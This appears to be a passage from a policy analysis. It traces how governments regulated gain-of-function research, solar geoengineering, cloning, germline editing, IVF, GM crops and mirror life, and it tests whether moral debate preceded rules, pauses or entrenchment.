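The advisory board had started revising the federal rules in January 2020 but stopped to concentrate on the pandemic (Zimmer and Mueller, 2023). COVID-19 exposed a weakness in the old definition, because a virus that kills only a small share of the people it infects can still cause a catastrophe if it infects enough people. The board's draft therefore extended review beyond pathogens with a high fatality rate (Zimmer and Mueller, 2022).

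Another difficulty was deciding what counted as a gain of function. In 2022, researchers at Boston University reported that a hybrid of two COVID-19 strains killed 80% of infected mice. The hybrid was deadlier than one parent, the omicron strain, but less deadly than the other, the original virus, which killed all the mice. Whether it had gained a function depended on which parent people compared it with.

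The White House issued a new policy in May 2024. It covered more experiments than before, but fewer than a proposal that had alarmed many scientists the previous year (University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024)). The policy replaced the vague phrase "gain of function" with "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential", as the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health explained. Lipsitch gave it an A minus, but regretted that the public would not receive detailed information about the risky projects (Zimmer and Mueller (2024)).

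Research institutions had a year to prepare for the policy. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order calling for its replacement. The order revived the term "gain of function", now as "dangerous gain-of-function research", and directed agencies to suspend federally funded work that met its definition. Grant holders who broke the rules could lose access to federal life-science funding for up to five years.

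In June, NIH ended its support for covered projects in certain foreign countries and suspended the rest. Grant holders had less than two weeks, until 30 June, to report any other work that might qualify, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*.

Many of the suspended projects had little to do with the experiments that started the controversy. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 suspended awards for tuberculosis research. NIH had flagged twelve of them under the order's clause on making a pathogen resistant to treatment. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, but it spreads slowly and antibiotics can usually cure it, so biosecurity experts do not normally consider it a pandemic threat. In July the American Society for Microbiology, writing for 40 organisations,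 told NIH that the suspensions were hampering work on treatments and diagnostics (ASM (2025)).

The White House missed the order's 120-day deadline for producing the replacement policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH and wanted strict limits, told Reason (2025) that the delay had no practical reason.

### A ban that depends on judgement

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), finally came out in July. It forbids federal funding for work with any biological agent if the work seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes and "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment, a wider range of hosts and the re-creation of an extinct pathogen. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, called it the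 first explicit prohibition on such research (NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026)).

The seven outcomes are almost the same as those in a March 2012 US policy, which resembled the Fink committee's list. But the 2012 policy applied to only fifteen named pathogens and toxins, and it required a review instead of imposing a ban. The 2026 policy applies similar wording to everything from flu to crop fungi.

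| | What it covers | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | Flu, SARS and MERS viruses made more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals | Halts new federal funding, with exemptions |
| 2017 framework | Enhanced pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people | Adds a review before funding |
| 2024 policy | Certain experiments on listed pathogens, and any pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential | Adds reviews before funding |
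| 2026 policy | Any biological agent, if the work risks one of seven outcomes and could cause serious harm | Bans federal funding |

The ban leaves room for judgment because, under a footnote, reviewers should weigh research's contribution to vaccines or treatments against its possible harm. Deciding whether an experiment is forbidden can therefore involve the same comparison of risks and benefits that people have argued over since 2014. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, said officials could apply the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, said researchers often can't predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they do it (Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*, 2026, a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*).

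Doubtful cases will go to a new independent board, which may recommend funding only if it finds the work is not dangerous gain-of-function research. The board may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which scientists say their work raises no concern. This addresses a weakness of the 2017 framework, under which the agency that wanted to fund a project decided whether anyone else should review it.

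The board was due in October 2026. The policy gives agencies 120 days to publish guidance in one passage and 180 days in another, so the deadline is either November 2026 or January 2027. Flagged projects stay suspended until both the board and the guidance are in place (NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026)). When the policy appeared, 40 projects suspended in 2025 were still on hold. About half were on tuberculosis, and some of the others studied antibodies and did not use live pathogens. The suspension has more clearly changed which research goes ahead than either earlier pause did, but much of the work it stopped posed little pandemic risk.

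Other restrictions go beyond gain of function. In October 2026 NIH revived a network that studies emerging diseases but barred it from looking for new viruses in wildlife, a ban that researchers said conflicted with the network's purpose (SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026)). NIH has also drafted a biosafety policy covering all biohazards to replace its recombinant DNA guidelines (NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026)).

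The ban still applies only to federal money. Institutions that receive federal money for life sciences must also report privately funded work of this kind, but the policy only encourages other laboratories to follow similar procedures. An interagency group will explore further controls, though stopping all such research in the United States would take new legislation, according to the policy. Until then, a company that takes no federal money can legally do many of these experiments in most states, subject to the existing security rules for listed pathogens.

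## What happened with geoengineering?

When American government scientists first warned a president in detail about carbon dioxide, geoengineering was the only remedy they discussed. In November 1965, Lyndon Johnson's science advisers reported that burning coal, oil and gas might markedly change the climate by 2000. They suggested scattering small reflective particles over large areas of ocean, and estimated that making the Earth 1% more reflective would cost about $500 million a year.

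Governments were then more interested in changing the weather, sometimes as a weapon. From 1967 to 1972 the US military seeded clouds over Southeast Asia, hoping rain would wash out North Vietnamese supply routes. After the programme became public, the United States and the Soviet Union drafted the Environmental Modification Convention, which opened for signature in 1977. It forbids its members to damage one another by modifying the environment in ways that have widespread, long-lasting or severe effects. The treaty is still binding, but it expressly exempts peaceful uses, so a country that cooled the planet to protect its own harvests would probably not violate it.

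### How particles would cool the Earth

The most studied method, stratospheric aerosol injection, imitates large volcanic eruptions. Aircraft would release sulphur dioxide in the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, where the gas turns into tiny droplets of sulphuric acid over several weeks. The droplets scatter some sunlight back to space. Rain would wash them out of the lower atmosphere within days, but in the stratosphere they last about a year while winds spread them around the globe.

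A small change in sunlight would have a large effect. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre on average, and doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps roughly 4 watts more:

extra sunlight to reflect ≈ 4 / 240 ≈ 1.7% of what the Earth absorbs

The best evidence that injecting sulphur into the stratosphere would cool the Earth comes from the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines in June 1991, which put around 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide there. The Earth's surface cooled by about half a degree Celsius over the following year. But Pinatubo erupted once and its effect soon faded, whereas geoengineers would have to keep replacing the particles for decades. In models of continuous release, new droplets tend to merge with old ones. Larger droplets reflect less light per tonne and fall sooner, so each further step of cooling takes more sulphur than the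 last.

The side effects are harder to predict than the cooling. Mihara lists possible damage to the ozone layer and more air pollution among the drawbacks of sulphate. Sunlight also drives evaporation, so in models, cancelling all the warming usually leaves less rain than there was before the warming. Particles released mainly in one hemisphere could push the tropical rains towards the other. Herzog and Parson note that reflecting sunlight would only approximately reverse changes in temperature and rainfall, and could not undo slow processes such as the loss of ice sheets. If people stopped abruptly after decades, the hidden warming would return quickly, which researchers call termination shock.

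Nobody has built the delivery system either. Most plans for the tropics assume a release height of about 20 kilometres, and no existing aircraft can carry heavy loads that high.

The feasibility of geoengineering is only partly settled. Hardly any climate scientist doubts that enough particles would cool the planet, but it is still unclear whether anyone could deliver them reliably for decades and predict how rainfall would change in a particular country. Small outdoor tests can show how particles clump and react, but not how the climate responds. A test large enough for its effects to stand out from natural variation would have to run for years over much of the world, and would be hard to distinguish from actual use. It may therefore be impossible to demonstrate the most disputed effects before geoengineering is used.

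### The taboo and Crutzen's essay

A few people continued to discuss the idea after 1965. The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko proposed burning sulphur in the stratosphere in 1974, and a US National Academy of Sciences panel compared the costs of several methods in 1992. The philosopher Dale Jamieson examined the ethics of deliberate climate change in 1996, for a small readership. Most climate scientists stayed away, although no law or funder required them to. Governments had begun negotiating emission cuts, and many scientists feared that a cheap technical fix would give politicians an excuse to stop. Jessica Wan, a climate scientist at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, says in *'It's extremely controversial'* (O'Callaghan, 2026) that the subject had been "pretty taboo for a long time" for this reason.

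In 2006 Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for research on the ozone layer, broke the taboo with an essay in *Climatic Change*. He noted that sulphur from power stations was killing hundreds of thousands of people a year but also reflecting sunlight, so cleaning the air would save lives and speed up warming. He calculated that putting one or two million tonnes of sulphur a year into the stratosphere, where it lasts much longer, could make up for the loss of the tens of millions of tonnes that people were emitting near the ground. He described cutting greenhouse gases as by far the best course, but called the hope of cutting them enough "a pious wish".

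Some colleagues had urged Crutzen not to publish. In an accompanying editorial, Ralph Cicerone, then president of the US National Academy of Sciences, defended publication and supported research but called for separate controls on any use. The essay contained no experiment and little new physics. It was influential because Crutzen's standing let younger scientists work on the subject without looking like cranks.

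In 2009 a Royal Society working group led by the oceanographer John Shepherd published the first thorough assessment of the field, *Geoengineering the climate*. The group rated stratospheric particles highly for effectiveness and affordability but poorly for safety. It gave priority to emission cuts, asked for a British research programme of about £10 million a year, and concluded that the greatest obstacles might be social, ethical, legal and political rather than technical. Among specialists, then, desirability became the main question between 2006 and about 2010, although nobody had demonstrated the technology.

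### What the international decisions do

The first international rules on geoengineering covered ocean fertilisation, because companies were already trying it. Ocean fertilisation means adding iron or other nutrients to seawater so that plankton bloom and absorb carbon dioxide, some of which sinks when they die. In the 2000s several firms hoped to sell carbon credits this way. In 2008 the members of the London Convention and its Protocol, two treaties on dumping waste at sea, agreed in a non-binding resolution that countries should allow ocean fertilisation only for legitimate research.

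Two years later in Nagoya, Japan, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity took up geoengineering in general, including sunlight reflection. According to *SRM Bans and Moratoria*, by SRM360, a non-profit that follows the field, their Decision X/33 invites governments to consider prohibiting geoengineering that may affect biodiversity until there is adequate governance, a scientific justification and proper consideration of the risks. It exempts small, carefully regulated field experiments.

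The decision only invites governments to consider a prohibition, so it is not binding. SRM360 found no country that had adopted one in response, and the United States has never joined the convention. Campaigners often call the decision a de facto moratorium, which SRM360 considers misleading. The decision has still been politically useful to them because they can point to a text that nearly every government accepted.

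In 2012 a company owned by a Haida village off western Canada put about 100 tonnes of iron compounds into the Pacific, hoping to revive the salmon and sell carbon credits. The following year the parties to the London Protocol adopted an amendment that would make their earlier rule binding. It would require countries to prohibit ocean fertilisation, the only form of marine geoengineering listed in its annex, though they could still permit it for research. It would not cover putting particles in the stratosphere. The amendment takes effect only when two-thirds of the parties have accepted it, and a decade later only a handful had.

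Governments have struggled to agree even on studying geoengineering. At the UN Environment Assembly in 2019, Switzerland and its allies failed to win agreement on an assessment of it. In 2024 Switzerland proposed an expert group, but again failed to win agreement and withdrew the proposal. Some countries wanted more research, while others, including many African states, wanted a commitment not to use the technology.

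### Three experiments that stopped

Researchers who planned to test parts of solar geoengineering outdoors mostly intended to release very little material. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* gives an example of about a kilogram of particles, far less than an aircraft emits in one flight. Three of these experiments became well known because they stopped.

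The Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering project (SPICE), led from the University of Bristol, planned to release only water, pumped up a hose to a balloon one kilometre high, to learn whether a much longer hose could one day carry particles to the stratosphere. The campaign organisation ETC Group led the opposition, with support from Friends of the Earth. The project's public funder postponed the test and withheld approval until after a public consultation.

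In 2012 the team gave up on the test. The engineer Hugh Hunt told Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled* that they had "had enough of waiting". Hunt and two others had also applied for a patent on the delivery system before the project began. Nobody accused them of wrongdoing, but some team members feared that opponents would accuse them of hoping to profit. SRM360's *Outdoor SRM Experiments* treats the patent, rather than the campaign, as the decisive cause.

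Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx), first proposed in 2014, would have gone further. The physicist David Keith and chemist Frank Keutsch wanted a balloon to release a small plume of calcium carbonate or sulphate and fly through it to measure how the particles behaved. The first flight, planned for June 2021 from Kiruna in northern Sweden, would have tested the equipment without releasing anything. Environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, objected to the purpose of the research and to not having been consulted.

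Accounts differ on who cancelled the test flight. An AFP story, *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021), says American and European scientists did, whereas SRM360 says the Swedish government did. Both played a part, since Harvard's advisory committee had recommended a delay and the Swedish state owns the company that runs the launch site. The researchers had suspended the project by August 2023. *An Update on SCoPEx*, which Shaw and Stock wrote for the university, explains that Keutsch abandoned the project in March 2024 and that the balloon platform would be used for other stratospheric research.

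The third experiment did begin, in April 2024, when University of Washington researchers started spraying sea salt from the deck of the *Hornet*, a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California. They were studying marine cloud brightening, which uses fine salt particles to make low clouds reflect more sunlight by giving them more and smaller droplets. The researchers had not told the public or local leaders about the test well in advance, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Are Not a Good Reason to Ban Geoengineering Research*. The city halted the test in May. The city's consultants found no measurable health risk, but in June the council voted unanimously not to let the test resume. Documents that reporters obtained in 2025 showed that the team had already discussed a later test over thousands of square kilometres of ocean.

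Opponents in these cases objected to the purpose of the tests and to who had been left out of the decision. They did not show in any of the cases that the planned release would harm anyone. Some governance experts cited by SRM360 think the "symbolic act of going outside" matters more to opponents than the particles. That seems right for SPICE, which would have sprayed water, but is less clear for Alameda, where the council's main complaint was that nobody had asked it.

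### Non-use, or research without use

In January 2022 a group of academics led by the political scientist Frank Biermann proposed an International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering. Governments that signed it would promise not to fund the research, allow outdoor experiments, grant patents, deploy the technology or promote it as a policy option in international bodies. Hundreds of researchers have signed an open letter supporting the agreement, but no country has adopted it. The campaign for the agreement opposes even exploring what it calls "planetary techno-fixes".

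The campaign argues that nobody can know the regional risks well enough in advance, that the prospect of a fix weakens the will to cut emissions, and that no existing institution could control the global temperature fairly. Better models might eventually answer the first argument, but they would not answer the third. That one is the hardest for supporters of research because the countries most exposed to a change in rainfall have little say in how the most powerful countries behave.

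Supporters reply that a desperate government might turn to the technology anyway, and that ignorance would make its decision worse. In the University of Houston Law Center's *New UH Law Center Report Offers Safe Permitting Model* (2026), the lawyers Tracy Hester and Craig Segall call the benefit "option value", meaning that people would understand the tool before they might need it. Research could also show that the tool is too dangerous. When Herzog and Parson wrote in 2016, every formal assessment body that had considered the question favoured more research.

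Several advisory bodies have proposed a middle position. In 2023 the Climate Overshoot Commission, a group of former political leaders and other public figures, recommended that countries suspend deployment and large experiments but allow small ones. The European Commission's chief scientific advisers recommended much the same for the European Union in 2024. The non-use campaign sets no condition for lifting the restrictions it proposes, so in practice it asks for a ban.

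Opinion among specialists and officials has since moved towards research, as hopes of holding warming to 1.5°C have faded. In October 2026 more than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik for a three-day summit on deliberate intervention in the climate. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes the summit as deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. According to Hiar's *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting* (2026), Cynthia Scharf, a former UN climate official, said the political conversation was shifting too, but "mostly behind closed doors". Opposition continues. The newsletter Solar Geoengineering Updates (2026) lists a working paper from May, which it attributes to the UN Environment Programme, whose title says the evidence does not support the technology as a viable climate solution.

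### Balloons, start-ups and a British programme

While universities were cancelling tests, the founder of a small company called Make Sunsets released two weather balloons containing a few grams of sulphur dioxide over Baja California in 2022, without asking the Mexican authorities. When the launches became public, Mexico's government announced that it would ban solar geoengineering, though SRM360 could not confirm that it did. Make Sunsets moved its launches to the United States, where it sells "cooling credits" to consumers. The amounts released are far too small to affect the climate, and many researchers resent the company for discrediting their field.

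Stardust Solutions is a more serious venture. Three Israeli physicists, two of whom had worked for their government's nuclear programme, founded it in 2023. *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026) reports that the total includes $60 million from a round announced in October 2025, and that the company has hired a Washington lobbying firm to seek rules and possible US government contracts. The company says it is doing research and development, not deployment. Governments would be the only plausible customers for a working system, so its investors will presumably earn little unless some government decides to use one.

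In April 2026 Stardust published its own safety principles for solar geoengineering, a field that has few others (Hiar (2026), in *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules*). The next month, after years of secrecy, it described its particles, which are about half a micron across and made of amorphous silica, a common food additive. One version has a core of calcium carbonate. The company hopes the particles will damage the ozone layer less than sulphate would.

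Experts who responded in SRM360's *Stardust Reveals Its Particles for Climate Cooling* praised some of the work but found large gaps. Keith, now at the University of Chicago, said Stardust's method of dispersing the particles was still a few orders of magnitude short of practical use. Ali Akherati of the research organisation Reflective pointed out that Stardust had measured the chemistry at room temperature, and that sulphuric acid already in the stratosphere would coat the particles, which might then behave much like the sulphate they were meant to replace. It is unclear whether Stardust has tested anything outdoors, and SRM360's *Stardust* lists the status of the company's experiments as undisclosed.

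Britain, by contrast, has been open about its research. In May 2025 its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) announced 21 projects in a programme now worth £56.8 million, which made the country one of the largest public funders in the field. Five of the projects include outdoor experiments. One would carry mineral dust as high as 22 kilometres in a box under a balloon, expose it to the stratosphere for up to a few weeks, and bring it all back. The teams must publish an environmental assessment and consult people nearby before they start. They may not release anything toxic, and any effect must fade within 24 hours or be fully reversible. These rules address the complaints about consultation in Kiruna and Alameda, but not the objection to the purpose of the research.

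### The American state bans

Tennessee banned geoengineering in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. The University of Houston Law Center counts 133 bills against sunlight reflection, weather modification or both in 38 states since 2023, nearly all of which have failed. Many of the sponsors were responding to the "chemtrails" belief that the white trails behind aircraft are chemicals somebody is secretly spraying on the population. The trails are mostly ice, formed when water vapour from the engines freezes. Serrano points out in *States Are Moving to Ban Weather Modification, Enshrining Conspiracy Into Law* that the Tennessee law declares "it is documented" that the federal government or its agents may conduct geoengineering experiments.

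These campaigners skipped the feasibility question because they believe in chemtrails, and so think the technology arrived years ago. Nordmann was worried about people who treat a remote possibility as certain to arrive. The campaigners' bans have had little practical effect on sunlight reflection, because nobody was doing it in those states. That is partly why they were easy to pass, as the germline laws of 1990 were. But they create difficulties for anyone who might later want to run an experiment, and for cloud seeding, an old method of encouraging rain or snow that the bills often don't distinguish from sunlight reflection.

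Opposition in Congress has the same roots. In 2025 Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican member of the House, introduced the Clear Skies Act, which would have made weather modification a federal crime, but it did not pass. *How a conspiracy-fueled campaign could turn Republicans against weather modification* (Hiar, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a campaign called the GeoFight was using lawsuits, donations and social media to get more Republicans to oppose the technology.

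After a company surprised residents by seeding clouds near Homer, Alaska, the Kenai Peninsula Borough passed a law on 20 October 2026 that requires anyone planning weather modification or a climate intervention to disclose it and get a permit, or face a fine. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Climate Permitting Works* (2026), Segall calls it the first law of its kind in the world. Segall had helped draft a similar proposal, so this is an advocate's assessment, but the episode shows that an angry community can require permits instead of banning the activity.

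### Does research lead to deployment?

Many opponents of small experiments accept that they are physically harmless but object because they expect research to lead to use. Scientists and firms would have careers and money to protect, each test would make the next one seem normal, and a government facing a disastrous heatwave would use whatever technology was ready. Geoengineering Monitor's *The HOME! Alliance celebrates the defeat of a high-profile solar geoengineering experiment* quotes campaigners who say the "ultimate goal" of such experiments is to legitimise the technology.

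This claim can't be tested directly because nobody has deployed solar geoengineering, but some of the steps are visible. The SPICE patent application gave researchers a possible financial interest before they had sprayed any water. The Alameda team was considering a much larger test before it had finished the small one. Stardust's investors need a buyer. *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) describes states as well as firms pursuing the technology for strategic advantage, which could push them towards use even if the scientists stayed cautious.

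Evidence also suggests that research can put people off geoengineering. Between 1993 and 2009, oceanographers ran about a dozen iron fertilisation experiments. The plankton usually bloomed, but researchers found little sign that much carbon stayed in the deep sea, and most of the firms pursuing the idea gave up. More recently, the Arctic Ice Project studied whether tiny glass beads could protect sea ice by reflecting sunlight, then ended its research amid concerns about the environment and how to spread the beads. Sixty years after Johnson's advisers proposed reflective particles, no government is known to be using them to cool the planet.

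That last fact is weaker evidence than it looks. For most of those sixty years hardly anyone did the research, and opponents stopped several of the experiments that might have advanced it. The Federation of American Scientists cites a count of 14 outdoor experiments completed, cancelled or planned between 2008 and 2028, of which only three were completed. We can't tell from so little research what a large, well-funded programme would do.

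A related fear is that research reduces the effort to cut emissions even if nobody ever uses the technology. In a German experiment by the economists Christine Merk, Gert Pönitzsch and Katrin Rehdanz, published in 2016, people who learned about stratospheric particles bought more carbon offsets than people who did not. This is mildly reassuring about individuals, but it is little evidence of how oil companies or finance ministers would respond, because they have more to gain from delay.

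The strong claim, that research makes deployment inevitable, is not well supported. Its supporters often argue that geoengineering is so cheap that some rogue state or billionaire would act alone once the method existed. But the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports that rogue players are unlikely to seize control of the Earth's temperature. A weaker claim, that research creates pressure for use when its funders profit only from use, is more convincing. That condition fits Stardust much better than it fits ARIA or a university laboratory. If the weaker claim is right, stopping public research may make matters worse by leaving the field to companies. Stardust grew while Harvard's project was stalling, though there is no proof that one caused the other.

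The dispute was still unresolved on 3 December 2026, when Kushnir and three co-authors, including Stardust founder Amyad Spector, made a new case for Stardust's kind of particle in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (Kushnir 2026). They accept that the world has not decided whether to reflect sunlight, but argue that engineered particles could help build the measuring tools that any decision would need. Better measurement would help a government reject the technology as well as approve it. It would also give Stardust a reason to put its particles in the air before anyone had decided.

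## Did the shift reliably come before rules, pauses or entrenchment?

Governments banned germline editing long before anyone could edit a human embryo, but they have barely regulated solar geoengineering after two decades of argument. Cloning and gain-of-function research fall between these two cases. The table gives the earliest instance of each event anywhere, counting funding conditions as binding rules.

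| | Reproductive cloning | Germline editing | Gain-of-function research | Solar geoengineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First serious desirability debate | 1966–71 | 1960s for human genetic engineering in general, 1983 for the germline | 2011–12, after a 2004 list of worrying experiments | 2006 |
| Demonstration | February 1997 (Dolly) | April 2015 (human embryos) | September 2011 (conference), 2012 (papers) | None of a working system; a volcano showed the cooling in 1991 |
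| Desirability dominates | February–March 1997 | 2015, among specialists | Between late 2011 and mid-2014 | Between 2006 and about 2010 |
| First pause | March 1997, voluntary | 1985, NIH committee | January 2012, voluntary | October 2010, non-binding UN decision |
| First binding rule | 1990, Germany | 1990, Germany and Britain | March 2012, US review of funded work | 2024, Tennessee |
| Present use | No known cloned child; a small trade in cloned animals | Three known children; laboratory research | No US federal funding since July 2026; private work mostly legal | A few tiny private releases |

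Some of these entries are open to argument. NIH's 1985 refusal to consider germline proposals was a condition of funding as well as a pause, so the first germline rule could be dated to that year. The 1977 Environmental Modification Convention would be the first binding rule on geoengineering if it did not exempt peaceful uses.

Subtracting the date of the shift from the date of the first binding rule gives a lag, which is negative when the rule came first:

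- Cloning: 1990 − 1997 = −7 years
- Germline editing: 1990 − 2015 = −25 years
- Gain-of-function research: anywhere from about −2 years to a few months, because the shift is hard to date
- Solar geoengineering: 2024 − (2006 to 2010) = 14 to 18 years

An average of these lags would be meaningless, and they also depend on the country. In the United States, the funding ban on cloning came ten days after the news about Dolly, by Herzog and Parson's count, but Congress never passed a statute. Britain made reproductive cloning a crime almost five years after Dolly. China made it a crime to implant an edited embryo nearly six years after the first embryo experiment, and a little over two years after the scandal over the twins.

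China had a rule against germline editing from 2003, but it carried no criminal penalty when He Jiankui broke it. *When Governance Lags* (Peterson and Nicholson, 2026) expresses the common view that high-stakes technologies have advanced faster than institutions were prepared to manage, citing gene editing as an example. That view is wrong about germline editing if it means there were no rules, but it is closer to the truth about enforcement.

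### Order, regularity and cause

The claim that the shift "reliably preceded" regulation could mean that desirability came to dominate the argument before governments acted, that a rule always follows the shift, or that governments acted because the argument had changed.

In all four cases, people seriously debated desirability before anyone made a binding rule. This is to be expected, since legislators rarely ban something nobody has objected to. But the shift to desirability clearly came before the first binding rule only for geoengineering. For cloning and germline editing, the first rule came years before the shift, and for gain-of-function research the dates overlap.

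The shift did not reliably come before pauses either. Within weeks of the shift, the biotechnology industry promised not to clone people, and the flu researchers stopped work while the shift was still under way. The UN biodiversity convention's advisers were already urging caution on geoengineering in May 2010, according to IPS's *U.N. Body Urges Caution on Synthetic Bacteria, Geoengineering* (2010). Governments adopted their decision on geoengineering that October, around the time the shift was ending.

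These cases can't show whether the shift comes before entrenchment, because none of the four technologies has become entrenched in its contested form. For example, no industry depends on cloning children or releasing particles into the stratosphere.

Testing whether rules reliably followed the shift requires a set place and time limit, because with nearly 200 countries, 50 American states and no deadline, some legislature will eventually pass something. In the United States, in the five years after the shift ended, the federal government restricted either research funding or what a regulator could spend money on in three of the four cases, all except geoengineering. If only acts of Congress count, the total falls to one of the four, the rider that stops the FDA from considering trials of edited embryos.

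A voluntary pause can also make a law less likely. Opponents of the 1998 cloning bill argued that the FDA's authority and the existing voluntary moratoria gave enough protection. Herzog and Parson conclude that those moratoria helped calm the public and forestall stricter regulation.

The evidence on cause is even weaker. A shift in 2015 can't have caused a law passed in 1990. Mostly appeals followed that shift. In October 2015, for example, UNESCO's bioethics committee asked for a halt to human germline editing until there had been a wider public debate (UN News (2015)). Dolly set off both the public argument about cloning and Clinton's funding ban, so the argument need not have caused the ban. Tennessee's geoengineering law owed more to belief in chemtrails than to anything specialists had been saying since 2006.

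In the gain-of-function case, the flu researchers' own pause seems to have helped provoke the argument that later brought on a stricter one. They lifted their pause before most countries had adopted specific safety rules. Herzog and Parson think the researchers used it mainly to reassure the public while keeping control themselves. Critics complained that a small circle of insiders had dominated the discussion. That resentment, together with the laboratory accidents of 2014, led to the wider federal pause.

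### Triggers and organised users

Triggering events predict the timing of rules better than the shift does. Clinton acted within days of the news about Dolly, Parliament within weeks of a court ruling on cloned embryos, and the White House within months of the laboratory accidents. In each case, officials could draw on objections people had already worked out.

The triggers are easy to pick out afterwards because we forget the events that led to nothing. Neither David Rorvik's cloning hoax nor Richard Seed's promise to clone a human produced a federal law.

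Governments have also acted without a triggering event. In 1995 they agreed on a treaty protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people. The Red Cross called it the first time since 1868 that states had banned a weapon of military interest before anyone used it in battle. *Differential Technology Development* lists the protocol among the more successful restrictions, though it notes that armies have since developed lasers that dazzle people instead.

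A third possible predictor is whether a technology has organised users. Sandberg argues that the cloning bans succeeded simply because demand was very low. Research cloning used the same technique but had organised supporters, and Congress never passed a ban that covered it.

A lack of users doesn't guarantee a rule, however, because it gives officials little reason to hurry. Solar geoengineering has had almost no users, and governments have done little about it.

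People with something to lose from a technology may matter as much as its users. Canada banned margarine for most of the years between 1886 and 1949, largely because the dairy industry lobbied for the ban, and the American film and music industries have backed bills against new recording machines. Sandberg thinks strong interest groups drive most attempts at restriction. When no such group pushes for controls, a technology tends to develop until it is hard to stop.

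Triggering events seem to best predict when governments act, while the presence of organised users better predicts what they leave alone. The earlier moral debate most clearly affects what the rules contain. For example, the American ban of 2026 includes, almost unchanged, a list of experiments that a committee drew up in 2004, when few people were paying attention.

### Two technologies that found users

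With IVF, a moral debate and a pause both came before entrenchment but did not prevent it. In the early 1970s, Paul Ramsey and Leon Kass objected to IVF as well as cloning, partly because nobody could know in advance whether IVF would harm the child. The first IVF baby was born healthy in England in 1978, and many infertile couples wanted the same treatment.

By then the American government had stopped funding most embryo research, initially because of the controversy over abortion. Herzog and Parson trace how a brief suspension became a long one. Congress imposed a four-month moratorium in 1974, and the rules that replaced it in 1975 required an ethics board to review each proposal. The board's charter and funding expired in 1980 and nobody renewed them, so no proposal could get the required review. Congress made the funding ban explicit in 1985, lifted it in 1993 and soon restored much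 of it through an annual budget amendment.

None of this stopped IVF, because clinics could charge patients for it. More than ten million children have been born through IVF. A government that banned it would face opposition from parents, doctors and an industry, and many people who once objected to IVF no longer try to stop it. In 1975, the strength of the moral debate might have led us to expect similar futures for IVF and cloning.

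IVF also helped prompt the early laws on germline editing. It had put human embryos in laboratories, so legislators had to decide what people could do with them. Britain's 1990 Act licensed fertility treatment, which patients wanted, and also forbade genetic changes that no clinic was offering.

Genetically modified crops became entrenched in one place while governments restricted them in another. From 1990, before firms sold these crops widely, the European Union required a risk assessment and official approval for them. Opposition grew during the 1990s. By the end of the decade, majorities in several European countries disapproved of developing genetically modified organisms, and vandals were repeatedly disrupting field trials.

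In 1999 twelve member states, enough to block any new approval, announced that they would suspend authorisations until there were stricter rules on risk assessment, labelling and tracing. The EU passed new regulations in 2001 and 2003 and resumed approvals in April 2004. From the late 1990s onwards, public argument was followed by a pause and then by tighter rules, as the simple theory predicts, but the first binding rule had come before all three. The EU's official position is that there was never a moratorium, only prudent assessment, so even a five-year halt can be hard to classify.

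The change in opinion was one of several causes. Herzog and Parson point out that the "mad cow" crisis, a scandal about infected beef, had weakened trust in the food industry, and that Green parties had influence in several governments. Some European farmers also had an economic interest in keeping the crops out, while large agricultural firms and exporting countries wanted them let in. Farmers in the United States adopted the crops quickly, and modified varieties now make up most of the planting of several major crops there. The crops worked equally well in Europe and the United States, so feasibility cannot explain the difference in adoption.

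### Mirror life

Scientists began a serious campaign against mirror life before anyone could make it, so neither a demonstration nor an accident could have prompted their opposition. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune defences, many antibiotics and the viruses that infect bacteria depend on the shapes of molecules, so they might fail to stop it.

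The first warning about mirror life came in 1992, according to BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, but it had little effect for years. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* (Lean, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes the enthusiasm of the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis, whose book *Regenesis* presented mirror organisms as a safe basis for industry because natural life could not interact with them. The EU, the United States and China all funded projects, some as recently as 2019.

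In December 2024 a large group of scientists, including Church, argued in *Science* that this same isolation from natural life could be catastrophic, because an escaped mirror bacterium might spread with little to stop it. They asked researchers not to create one and funders not to support such work.

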